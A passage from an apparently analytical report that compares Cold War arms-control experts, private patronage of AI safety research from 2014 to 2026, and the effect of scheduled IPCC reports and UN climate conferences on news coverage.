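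*Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista's history of the scientists and peace activists who worked across the Cold War divide, is the main study of the Soviet side. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* tests each link in that book's account. When Pugwash began, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to talk about security. The Americans had already worked out their case against missile defence, and Rani finds no sign that the conferences themselves generated new policy ideas, but they did change minds. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical of the American case. Later that year, after several informal meetings with Americans, he was more sympathetic, and two American scientists who knew him before and after credited those meetings.

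Soviet scientists could have read the same argument in American journals, but the journals presented it as advice about American interests. In person, the Americans could explain why limits would also be good for the Soviet Union, answer objections and try again at the next meeting. Former participants remembered these conversations as important. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* describes a 1980s letter in which a group of Soviet scientists recalled that American physicists had helped convince senior Soviet colleagues in the late 1960s that missile defences were futile and counterproductive.

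It is much harder to show that the scientists then convinced their government. Some of them had access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, or to senior colleagues whom both men respected. In 1967 a leading Soviet scientist and a military official disagreed about missile defence at a Pugwash conference, and political leaders heard about it. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, a smaller forum that had grown out of Pugwash. There is very little direct evidence that scientists made the case to leaders, but this does not strongly suggest that they did not, since Soviet policymaking was secret and few records of any advice on arms control have become public.

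The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in 1969. By then the Soviet government was itself using the strategic argument against missile defence, in public and in private. The treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. In 1974 the two governments cut this to one site each. Under these limits, neither country could defend its whole territory. The treaty stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

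### How much difference the experts made

Rani thinks two explanations of the Soviet decision are about equally likely. In one, the leaders' technical advisers had all concluded that missile defence would not work, so the leaders had little to lose by giving it up and would have signed for the sake of better relations with Washington, whatever they thought about stability. In the other, which Evangelista favours, the leaders still had hopes for the technology, and the scientists' warnings were crucial in persuading them to limit it. On this evidence, there is roughly an even chance that the scientists were decisive, and perhaps less, because the leaders also heard the argument from American officials. McNamara had made it to Kosygin in person at a summit in June 1967, and Kosygin had rejected it.

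Pugwash is also a famous success, so it is weak evidence of what such meetings usually achieve. One commenter on Rani's study raised this problem, and she replied that she wanted to know how much unofficial diplomacy can achieve at its best.

The experts' influence is easier to see in the content of the 1972 treaty than in its timing. Haas accepts that leaders sometimes consult specialists to justify a policy they have already chosen, and may blame them if it fails. Both governments also had political reasons to want an agreement that year. Richard Nixon flew to Moscow to sign it in an election year, and Brezhnev wanted an arms-control success. But these motives do not explain why the agreement limited defences, which few politicians would have thought of as the dangerous part of an arsenal.

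The experts did not all agree. Adler describes the arms controllers as several factions who agreed enough to work together against intellectual and policy rivals. An opposing school, dating back to William Borden's *There Will Be No Time* (1946), held that a country could fight and win a nuclear war by attacking military targets. Many senior officers found the arms controllers' theories odd. Even Wohlstetter, whose studies helped found the doctrine, defended the American missile-defence programme in 1969 because it would protect missile silos. Such disagreement fits poorly with Haas's requirement of shared beliefs about causes. The rivals also kept a good deal of influence, since the Pentagon's war plans still gave priority to Soviet military sites after McNamara publicly endorsed deterrence.

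Boyer's objection is more serious for anyone who hopes that experts will keep a public issue alive, because he counts the experts' work among the causes of public apathy. By the 1960s nuclear strategy had become an esoteric subject for a small circle of analysts, whom one critic called "the new priesthood", and citizens who wanted to follow it found the vocabulary impenetrable. Deterrence theory was also reassuring, because it suggested that large arsenals made war less likely.

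They were probably a minor cause. Vietnam and the end of visible testing explain the sudden drop better than a body of theory that had been developing since the 1940s. Wiesner complained in 1967 that hardly anyone seemed to care about missile defence, but by 1969 opponents were holding rallies and the Senate approved the programme only narrowly. Even so, the specialists had no reliable way to turn their knowledge into public concern. In 1975, eleven years after Rabinowitch first remarked on the public's apathy, Samuel Day, his successor at the *Bulletin*, was still deploring it.

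### The loss of the largest funder

The field depended heavily on private money. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest American charitable foundations, had supported nuclear security work since the 1980s. It gave about $100 million between 2015 and 2020, or around $17 million a year, but decided in 2021 to stop funding the field.

The MacArthur Foundation had organised its recent grants as a "Big Bet", a programme with ambitious goals and a deadline. The goals listed in its *Nuclear Challenges* included a stronger and more stable system of nuclear agreements by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. A review found no realistic path to either, but it also found that grantees had helped keep channels open between governments. *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* gives the lack of a path as the foundation's reason for ending the programme. By that standard,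 a group could preserve contacts and expertise through a bad decade for arms control and still be counted as a failure.

The MacArthur Foundation made its last nuclear grants in 2022, after committing about $30 million to a three-year wind-down. The largest part, $12.8 million, went to ten established organisations that it considered the basis of the field. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, expected a funding gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, even with money from new funders. The field had few other donors. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding* reports that grantees thought nuclear security had been hit hardest of the fields MacArthur was leaving at the time.

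The fullest evidence on what happened next comes from the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), which draws on 62 interviews with grantees, funders and other experts held between December 2022 and July 2024. Nearly half of the ten established organisations had found at least some replacement money. Most still doubted they could carry on as before. A couple thought they or the whole field were in crisis, and a couple were confident. These are early impressions, mostly from people with a stake in future grants, and grantees were still spending some of MacArthur's money when the interviews ended. The interviews show that organisations were under strain, but they cannot be used to determine how many specialists left.

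The evaluation also suggests that the community is ageing, though the evidence is indirect. The same people had led the field for decades, and newcomers found it hard to establish themselves. Several grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to go, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The evaluators judged the field good at producing research but weak at building public support for its policies, much as Boyer had judged the strategists of the 1960s.

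A major part of the field's official work has since ended too. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no replacement ready. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for inspections, though Russia's suspension of the treaty in 2023 had already ruled those out. Within a few years, arms control had lost its largest foundation donor and its main treaty, as American policy moved towards a nuclear build-up. Losing both is harder for a body of experts to survive than losing one, because a treaty gives governments a reason to employ specialists when donors lose interest.

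### The four questions, and the comparison with AI

The arms controllers did best at keeping expertise. Their network survived the drop in public attention and was useful again in 1983, when President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a partly space-based missile defence. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms* describes how Soviet scientists then organised a new committee, contacted American colleagues and advised their government to rely on cheap countermeasures instead of copying the programme. In the 1990s, according to *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, the same community supported joint American and Russian work on nuclear security, though many of those projects later faltered.

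The specialists also helped keep arms control on the official agenda. SALT began in a year when only 2% of Americans named nuclear war as a leading problem. The American and Soviet governments had their own reasons to negotiate, but the specialists gave them a workable subject for the talks.

The arms-control specialists did little to revive public attention. It returned with the campaign for a nuclear freeze, which the American researcher Randall Forsberg launched in 1980 with a short call for both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Forsberg wrote it in language ordinary people could follow, partly to get around the arms-control establishment. Yet she had first learned about test-ban negotiations while working as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. A standing institution thus unintentionally helped to train the person who revived the issue.

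The arms-control specialists have a mixed record on protective action. The ABM Treaty restrained missile defences for thirty years, but SALT left both sides free to put more and better warheads on their missiles. Some critics argued that arms control had taken the place of disarmament.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum about *The emergence of cooperation* describes the arms controllers as similar in many ways to the effective altruism community, a philanthropic movement that has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. One real similarity is that both were small groups that worked on a danger before most officials understood it. But AI specialists lack the common doctrine and treaty process that helped the arms controllers.

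Most arms controllers could judge a weapon by asking whether it made a first strike more tempting, but AI specialists have no comparable test. The May 2023 statement on extinction risk proposed no policy, and specialists disagree about whether misuse, accident or loss of control is the main danger. By Haas's criteria, they look more like several communities than one.

AI specialists are more like the arms controllers in their access to government. Government AI institutes employ specialists and advise ministers, as Wiesner advised presidents. But Wiesner's colleagues could also influence negotiators on both sides of a dispute. Government AI summits since 2023 have produced declarations rather than limits on AI systems that inspectors could check, so specialists have no equivalent of the SALT delegations to advise. During a long lull in public attention, AI specialists could not count on a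 treaty process to keep governments interested in their skills, and would depend more on whoever paid their salaries.

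## Private funding during the quiet years of AI risk

Between about 2016 and 2021, few members of the public thought about AI risk, and no government had an institute devoted to it. The number of specialists grew anyway because a few rich people chose to pay them. This kind of funding, called patronage, depends on the funder's judgement rather than on public attention. A government agency depends for its budget on politicians who answer to voters, and a membership organisation has to keep its members interested, but a patron can go on paying for decades without persuading anyone else. A patron can also stop for reasons unrelated to the danger, as the MacArthur Foundation did when it stopped funding nuclear security because it saw no path to its goals.

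### From one gift to a regular funder

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young Boston non-profit, published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Many leading AI researchers signed it, and Elon Musk responded with $10 million for a worldwide grant programme. That July, FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

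Musk gave the money during the first rise in attention to AI risk, so his gift is not a pure case of patronage in a quiet period. But the teams had up to three years to spend it. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) assumed that they spent 37% in 2016 and the rest later. On that assumption, the gift paid for work in the quiet years that followed.

Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million to the programme. The funder, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In May 2016 its head, Holden Karnofsky, announced that AI risk would become a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He also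 thought the work was neglected, because Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder of similar size. He argued that philanthropy is well suited to supporting a field steadily while it grows, by backing groups for their leadership and mission before they have much to show.

None of these reasons depends on public opinion. Karnofsky even saw publicity as a hazard. He thought efforts to raise the profile of AI risk had already led to some inaccurate reporting, which could prompt premature regulation.

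In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. In January 2019 it gave $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which studies AI and national security for American policymakers. Only part of the centre's work concerns catastrophic risk.

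In 2014, before Musk's gift, two older groups did nearly all the work on AI risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley studied the mathematics of making advanced AI pursue the goals its designers intend, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford studied long-term dangers more broadly. AI Impacts estimates that together they spent $1.75 million that year. The Oxford institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk then shared a £1 million grant from the Musk programme. The University of Oxford expected the grant to make the Oxford institute the largest of its kind in the world (*Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015).

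MIRI relied more on individual donors. *Timeline of AI safety* records several gifts in 2017 from people who had grown rich as cryptocurrency prices rose. In 2021, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, MIRI received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

### Spending and attention, year by year

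Nobody has measured spending on AI risk in the same way over the whole period, so the table below combines several sources. The figures up to 2017 come from AI Impacts. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* supplies the 2023 grants and the figures for 2019 and 2020, which it takes from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and the philosopher Toby Ord. The 2024 figures come from a later table in the same overview. The last two rows add up funding from the main funders in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest for people seeking grants.

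| Year | Estimated spending, $ million | What the estimate covers | Public attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.75 | Organisations working explicitly on AI risk | First rise |
| 2015 | 3.3 | Same | First rise |
| 2016 | 6.6 | Same | Low |
| 2017 | 10.5 | Same, forecast in February | Low |
| 2018 | no estimate | | Low |
| 2019 | 40 | Donors in effective altruism | Low |
| 2020 | 10 to 50 | Work to reduce AI risk | Low |
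| 2021 | no estimate | | Low |
| 2022 | no full estimate | | 7% name AI unprompted as an extinction risk |
| 2023 | 80 | Three grant-making funds | Peak, 46% concerned that AI will end the human race |
| 2024 | 81 | Same three funds | Dip, 36% concerned |
| 2025 | 500 to 550 | Main funders, with some double counting | 37% in March, 43% in June |
| 2026 | 1,800 | Same, expected | New high |

Spending rose more than twentyfold between 2014 and 2019. The earlier estimates include company teams and the 2019 one does not, so the actual growth was probably larger. Public attention was too low to have driven it. The patronage explanation also fits 2023 and 2024, when public concern peaked and then dipped while the three funds' combined spending stayed almost the same.

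The apparent jump in funding in 2025 comes largely from counting more kinds of work. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's 2024 commitments at $168 million, including security and efforts to bring people into the field. By the funder's own count, commitments doubled to $351 million in 2025, when public concern was still below its 2023 peak.

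The growth was also less smooth than the table suggests. *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* fitted a straight line to the funder's yearly totals from 2015 to 2021 and found an average rise of about $9 million a year, after inflation. But the line explained only 42% of the variation, and with just seven points, a trend this strong would turn up by chance about one time in nine. Part of the unevenness comes from accounting, because Open Philanthropy records a five-year grant entirely in the year it makes it. A centre could therefore have a steady income while its funder's totals rose and fell.

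### What the money kept in being

By 2016 more than 50 organisations had programmes on AI risk, although most were tiny. MIRI had the largest research team, with seven research fellows. Private funding therefore mainly preserved expertise, and several lines of work connect grants made in the quiet years to the events of 2023.

*New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reported grants of $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from the Oxford institute, enough to employ one part-time researcher until September 2016. AI Impacts later surveyed machine-learning researchers about when AI would overtake human abilities and how bad the outcome might be. By the time it repeated the survey in 2022, it had larger grants. About half of the researchers who answered that survey gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Journalists and campaigners quoted that figure throughout 2023. Without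 the survey, they would have had to rely on the opinions of individual scientists.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a young researcher, organised a workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2016 with money from the Musk programme. He later became a professor at Berkeley, where he helped supervise Dan Hendrycks, a doctoral student with an Open Philanthropy fellowship. Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023. Open Philanthropy gave the centre $5.2 million in November 2022 and another $4 million in April 2023. Hendrycks would probably have become a researcher without private donors, because the US National Science Foundation also supported his doctorate, but it is harder to see who else would have paid for the centre.

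Russell used the grants to build a research group on AI systems that learn what people want. In July 2023 he testified to a Senate subcommittee on how to regulate AI, but senators would probably have invited him without the grants, because he was already a co-author of the standard AI textbook. The grants helped him more in taking on students.

Newcomers to AI safety needed experienced researchers to train them. In summer 2023, a training programme that paired beginners with established researchers accepted about 60 of its 460 applicants. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* suggests that mentors were scarcer than money, since the programme cost less than $1 million. A funder can raise a budget within weeks of a surge in interest, but training a mentor takes years. This is a good argument for funding researchers even when interest is low.

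Private funding did much less for the official agenda. From 2019, American officials could get advice from the Georgetown centre, but no private grant could oblige them to meet every year about AI risk. The funders also did not try hard to revive public attention. AI Impacts found little outreach work in 2017 and attributed this to organisations' fear of framing the issue badly. As for protective action, donors paid for research that companies might use but had no authority to make them use it.

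### Whether companies or universities would have paid

After about eighteen months of the Musk programme, Open Philanthropy tried to assess how much of the funded work would have happened anyway. In its 2017 review, a programme officer picked out four of the 37 projects as especially likely to help the field grow. He judged nine others promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme. Eight grants had gone to people or groups in effective altruism who might well have done similar work anyway, and the same was true of at least some of the six policy projects. These figures suggest that the programme clearly made a difference to perhaps a quarter to a third of the projects it funded. The officer had little confidence in his judgements because he had not studied the projects in depth, and he had also helped to run the programme.

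The review also expressed increased concern that academics would relabel their existing research as safety work to win grants. If so, some of the research would have happened anyway under another label, and the problems that donors cared about most would have received less attention.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts universities' own spending on AI safety at about $1 million a year, within a range of $220,000 to $64 million. The high figure includes a good deal of research on making AI reliable or understandable that was done for other purposes. Public funding specifically for AI safety came late. The National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme for 2023 and 2024, and a quarter of that money came from Open Philanthropy.

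The case for companies is stronger. In late 2016, Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each. By 2023, DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture were together spending about $32 million a year on safety teams. That estimate is the likely size of each team multiplied by the cost of a researcher, taken as roughly twice the salary, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $19 million to $54 million. Companies had commercial reasons to pay for some of this research, since a model that doesn't follow instructions is hard to sell. OpenAI developed the method of training models on human feedback that later made chatbots usable.

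But the companies had built their teams partly with donors' help. AI Impacts notes that several key researchers had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from non-profit and academic groups. OpenAI had also received $30 million from Open Philanthropy. Without donors, companies would probably still have paid for technical work close to their products, perhaps a few years later. They would have been much less likely to pay outsiders to forecast dangerous AI or work out how governments should restrain it. Donors are also least sure of their own judgement on policy work. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* says it is difficult to know which policy goals would help, since tighter American and European regulation might reduce the risk or might move AI development to countries with lower safety standards.

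### How patronage failed

By 2023 the field clearly depended on Open Philanthropy, which gave $46 million of the $80 million that came from the three funds in the table that year. Most of the rest came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The third, the Long-Term Future Fund, made smaller grants to individuals, but it was not fully independent of Open Philanthropy, which had provided about 40% of its money in 2022.

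Grantees knew the danger of depending on one funder. According to Coefficient Giving, many of its best grantees want less than half of their money to come from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. If a group limits Good Ventures to about half of its income, each dollar from another donor lets it accept roughly one more from Good Ventures. The limit reduces the harm if Good Ventures suddenly stops giving, but losing a smaller donor can cost the group up to twice what that donor gave.

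In November 2022, AI safety projects suddenly lost one of their funders, the FTX Future Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had set up the fund in February of that year. By August it had given about $32 million to AI safety projects, including $5 million to Ought, a laboratory building AI tools for research, and $250,000 for the AI Impacts survey. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund closed. Many recipients had to return money they had received after 11 August as part of the bankruptcy process.

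Before FTX went bankrupt, its fund had been giving to AI safety at a rate of more than $60 million a year, more than Open Philanthropy gave in all of 2023. Replacement funding was small. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* lists $8.5 million to $9.7 million in 2023 commitments from four newer grant-makers, but not all of it was for AI, and the paper does not establish how much was new money. FTX's collapse had nothing to do with whether AI was dangerous, so it is a fairly clear example of an issue losing support because of its funder's other affairs. The field survived, partly because Open Philanthropy kept giving and partly because ChatGPT appeared less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. If FTX had failed in 2019, new supporters would have been much harder to find.

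The Future of Humanity Institute closed for another reason. Its researchers depended on Oxford University to host them, which donors could not compel. According to a final statement by its staff, the Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from hiring or raising funds in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The university closed it on 16 April 2024, nineteen years after Nick Bostrom founded it and less than a year after public attention to AI risk, an issue it had helped define, reached its peak.

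Peters and Hogwood would call this a termination, since nobody set up a replacement at Oxford. But some of the expertise had already left with the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the institute, became an independent non-profit in 2021 and continued to advise governments.

### The charge that donors made the issue

Some critics think the patrons had too much influence. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies AI's present harms, argued in *Wired* in November 2022 that billionaires linked to effective altruism had used their money to steer AI research towards speculative dangers. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt goes further, describing the organisations that warn of extinction as an industry that a few donors built to spread fear.

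Grant records show that donors paid for the survey that journalists quoted, the centre that organised the extinction statement and many of the specialists whom governments consulted in 2023. Donors also chose which risks to fund, and a student who wanted to study biased hiring software could not expect much money from them. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, for example, leaves out research on fairness, privacy, jobs and disinformation on the grounds that extreme risks are more neglected.

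Defenders of private funding reply that the most influential warnings in 2023 came from scientists who did not need donors' money. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left his job at Google that May to speak freely about the dangers of AI. But many younger researchers did depend on donors, so the complaint still applies to them.

The timing of public concern is harder for the critics to explain. In December 2022, after nearly eight years of grants, only 7% of Americans named AI unprompted as an extinction risk. Concern became widespread only when millions of people could try the technology. Donors able to manufacture public alarm should have done so before ChatGPT, and Karnofsky's wariness of publicity suggests that the largest donor wasn't trying to. It seems fairer to say that donors had prepared an explanation and a group of experts by the time the public began to ask questions.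 That gave their view of the danger a large advantage over rival views, and critics are right to object that no one outside the funds had a say in it.

### Funding in 2026

Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. It committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that researches how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, known as alignment. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years.

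Coefficient Giving has also sped up its grant decisions. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grant-maker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman twelve days after their first conversation. Tsimerman wants to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient Giving says it is moving quickly mainly because its staff think transformative AI may be only a few years away, and because they want organisations to be large enough to use a wave of new donations that they expect but cannot yet measure.

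Some of the new money has already arrived. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organisation directed over $200 million across all its causes in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice the 2024 amount. *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts $350 million in 2026 from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, up from $60 million in 2025. It also forecasts $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, though that sum includes funding for biosecurity, cybersecurity and work on AI's effects on young people. On these estimates, Coefficient Giving's share of the total would fall from about 70% in 2025 to a little over half in 2026.

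Having more donors makes the field less dependent on one couple, but many of them draw their wealth from the same industry. The OpenAI Foundation's resources depend on OpenAI's value. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Grantees who want to slow or restrict these companies may hesitate to say so, or suspect that others are hesitating.

Many patrons now get their wealth from AI companies, which also weakens the main advantage of patronage, that the money need not fall when public attention does. In the quiet years, the largest donor's fortune came from Facebook, and AI researchers' salaries did not depend on excitement about AI. If AI companies now lost much of their value because progress had stalled, the public would probably lose interest in AI risk at about the same time as many patrons lost their money.

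## Reports and summits on a fixed calendar: the climate record

Private donors can pay specialists through quiet years, but they cannot make ministers or newspapers take up a subject on a given day. A report or conference scheduled years ahead comes closer. It creates scheduled attention, meaning news coverage prompted by a date set in advance. A flood makes news whenever it happens, but editors know well ahead of time when the next UN climate conference will open and can book a reporter's flight.

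The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a large scientific assessment every five to nine years, and the UN climate conference, known as the COP, meets almost every year.

### How the IPCC writes a report

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, and 195 countries belong to it. The panel does no research. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess thousands of published papers, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026), one of a series of accounts from inside the panel's closed meetings. Each assessment goes through the same steps:

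1. Governments elect a bureau of climate experts to lead the cycle and agree which reports to produce.
2. Governments approve an outline of each report. They and observer organisations nominate authors, and the bureau selects from the nominees.
3. Three working groups write a report each, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation, which means limiting emissions.
4. Experts review one draft, experts and governments review the next, and governments review the last.
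5. Government delegates approve each report's summary for policymakers line by line.
6. Authors combine the findings in a synthesis report, and delegates approve its summary line by line as well.

Line-by-line approval is slow, and some scientists think the need for agreement makes the reports understate the danger. But a government that has accepted every sentence of a summary cannot easily dispute the science at the next climate conference.

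The panel completed its six assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023. The gaps have grown from five years to nine, so the calendar is only loosely fixed. Working groups publish their reports separately, and the sixth cycle also produced three special reports, so newspapers have several occasions in each cycle to cover the panel's work.

IPCC authors are volunteers, so universities and research institutes pay most of the cost of maintaining their expertise. The IPCC gives the authors a reason to review the whole field together every few years, regardless of public attention. The organisers of international AI safety reports have since used it as a model.

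### How the climate conference works

The Conference of the Parties (COP) is the meeting of the countries that have joined a 1992 treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. It has met every year since 1995 except 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic prevented it. Hosting rotates among the world's regions, and the host country normally provides the president, who runs the talks and chooses themes to promote. Countries decide by consensus.

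The conference keeps subjects on its official agenda partly through a rule that any item countries do not finish goes automatically onto the next session's agenda unless they decide otherwise. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that three items were carried over this way in November 2026, including one on the features of national climate pledges. Nobody has to persuade ministers that these subjects still matter, but an item can come back year after year without a result.

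The Paris Agreement of 2015 added more deadlines. Each country must submit a new emissions pledge every five years. Governments also formally assess their collective progress every five years, in a process called the global stocktake. They completed the first in 2023, and the second ends at COP33 in late 2028.

These deadlines produce documents more reliably than action. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summary of the 2025 Belém conference (2026) notes that most countries submitted their third round of pledges well after the deadline and a few had still not done so. Together, the pledges fell far short of what the Paris Agreement's goals require. Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks* says that leaders have failed to slow the rise in global temperature. That is a poor record on protective action, although emissions might have been even higher without the conferences.

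### What the dates do to news coverage

The claim that scheduled conferences draw attention to climate change is easier to test than most claims about institutions. Governments set the dates years in advance, so heavy news coverage during a conference cannot have caused its timing. Researchers can therefore compare coverage during conferences with coverage before and after.

Schäfer, Ivanova and Schmidt (2014), in *What Drives Media Attention for Climate Change?*, did this for two leading newspapers each in Australia, Germany and India. For every month from 1996 to 2010, they calculated the share of articles that mentioned climate change. The six papers printed about 44,000 such articles. They then used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant.

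Mahl and Guenther (2021), in *Issue attention (Climate and Environment Coverage)*, measured COPs by the share of days in the month on which the conference met. They coded IPCC assessments as 1 in a month of publication and 0 in any other month. The rival explanations included temperatures, storms and floods, parliamentary debates, press releases from companies and environmental groups, and films such as *An Inconvenient Truth*.

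*Climate change coverage* (2013), by the same researchers, reports that climate summits strongly raised coverage in Australia, Germany and India, while IPCC assessments raised it only in Germany. Weather had no systematic effect in Australia or India, and the effect of floods in Germany probably came mostly from one severe flood in 2002.

The weak result for IPCC assessments is less informative than it looks, because the panel completed only two in those fifteen years, leaving very few months for estimating an effect. Monthly figures also cannot show whether a spike lasts three days or three weeks.

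Weekly figures for nine German newspapers from 1990 to 2021 show this far more clearly. In an average week, 1.56% of their articles dealt with climate change. In the week a COP opened, the share rose by 0.80 percentage points, or about half. Coverage was higher for five weeks, from the week before the opening to the third week after it, and the weekly increases add up to 2.6 percentage points. These estimates account for differences between newspapers, unusual years and elections. They also hold after an adjustment for the time of year, which matters because nearly all COPs take place in November or December.

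A COP can briefly but sharply increase coverage and hardly change the year's total. If one of these newspapers prints 1,000 articles a week, it would normally run about 16 on climate change, and about 24 in the week a COP opens. Over the five weeks, the conference would add about 26 articles, or about 3% of the roughly 810 the paper would print on climate change in a year.

An IPCC publication raised the share by 0.61 points in its first week and by 1.1 points in total over two weeks. For every 100 extra articles about the IPCC, the German papers printed about 131 extra articles on climate change, so some of the added coverage did not mention the panel. The corresponding figure for COPs was 103, so they prompted less of this wider coverage. IPCC publications had no detectable effect in the 1990s but a clear one between 2012 and 2021, a period that includes the fifth assessment and the first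 part of the sixth.

The size and length of a spike don't show whether coverage settles at a higher level afterwards. Wozniak, Wessler and colleagues (2021), in *The Event-Centered Nature of Global Public Spheres*, looked for a lasting change in eight newspapers from Germany, India, South Africa and the United States. They counted 19,593 articles by week, from July 2012 to the end of 2019. One of their variables represented an effect that lasts only while a COP is meeting, and another represented a permanent change in coverage from the Paris conference of 2015.

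They found that reporting quickly returned to its earlier patterns after each conference, including Paris. They found a similar result for Fridays for Future, the school strikes that Swedish student Greta Thunberg started in 2018.

Media attention to scheduled events also misses many readers. In seven and a half years, the South African tabloid *Daily Sun* printed 27 articles on climate change that met the researchers' criteria, while *The New York Times* printed 4,242. *COP26*, from Climate Matters, a University of Hamburg project that monitors online news, found record media attention around the 2021 conference in Glasgow. Even then, only about 2 to 4% of news items mentioned climate change, and Germany's biggest tabloid, *Bild*, consistently ignored it.

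### The years after Copenhagen

The hardest test of the calendar came after COP15 in Copenhagen in December 2009. Governments had made the summit their deadline for a new climate treaty but failed to agree on one. In most of the 27 countries that Schäfer and colleagues compared, media coverage jumped in 2006 and 2007, stayed high until the end of 2009 and then fell. British public concern had already been declining since 2007.

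Governments kept meeting on schedule, in Cancún in 2010, Durban in 2011, Doha in 2012 and Warsaw in 2013, and the IPCC published its fifth assessment in 2013 and 2014. Coverage still did not stay near its 2009 level, so fixed dates alone were not enough to keep the issue in the news. One reason may be that the conferences added little coverage. In Germany, the opening of a COP raised the share of climate articles by an average of only 0.51 points between 2002 and 2011. That average includes Copenhagen, so the less dramatic conferences probably added even less.

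The data are incomplete for the years when coverage was lowest. The monthly comparison of Australia, Germany and India ends in 2010, and the four-country weekly counts begin in mid-2012. Still, the spikes are so small relative to a year's coverage that they probably could not have prevented the decline.

The calendar was much more effective at keeping climate change on the official agenda. In Durban, two years after the failure in Copenhagen, governments set a 2015 deadline for a new agreement, which they met in Paris. The press had largely turned to other subjects when they set it. Governments might have resumed negotiations without an annual conference, since the scientific warnings continued, but someone would first have had to call a meeting and persuade the others to come, whereas the Durban meeting was already scheduled.

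The later revival of public attention does not seem to have started with a scheduled event. Thunberg began her strike on 20 August 2018, before the IPCC approved its special report on 1.5°C of warming that October. The report may well have helped the revival by giving the movement a scientific authority to quote. Scheduled events have not prevented another decline either. Climate Matters' *Decreasing Climate Media Coverage in the United States and Germany* (2025) found that after several years of heavier coverage, climate change's share of the news was shrinking in most of the American and German outlets it tracked, even though the COP had met every year.

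The German figures up to 2021 give little support to the common explanation that editors tire of reporting on the same meeting each year. The effect of a COP's opening week was 1.4 points in the final decade, nearly three times the effect in the decade before. But journalists were becoming more interested in climate change generally over that period, which could have hidden some fatigue with the conference.

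### Who shapes the news from a conference

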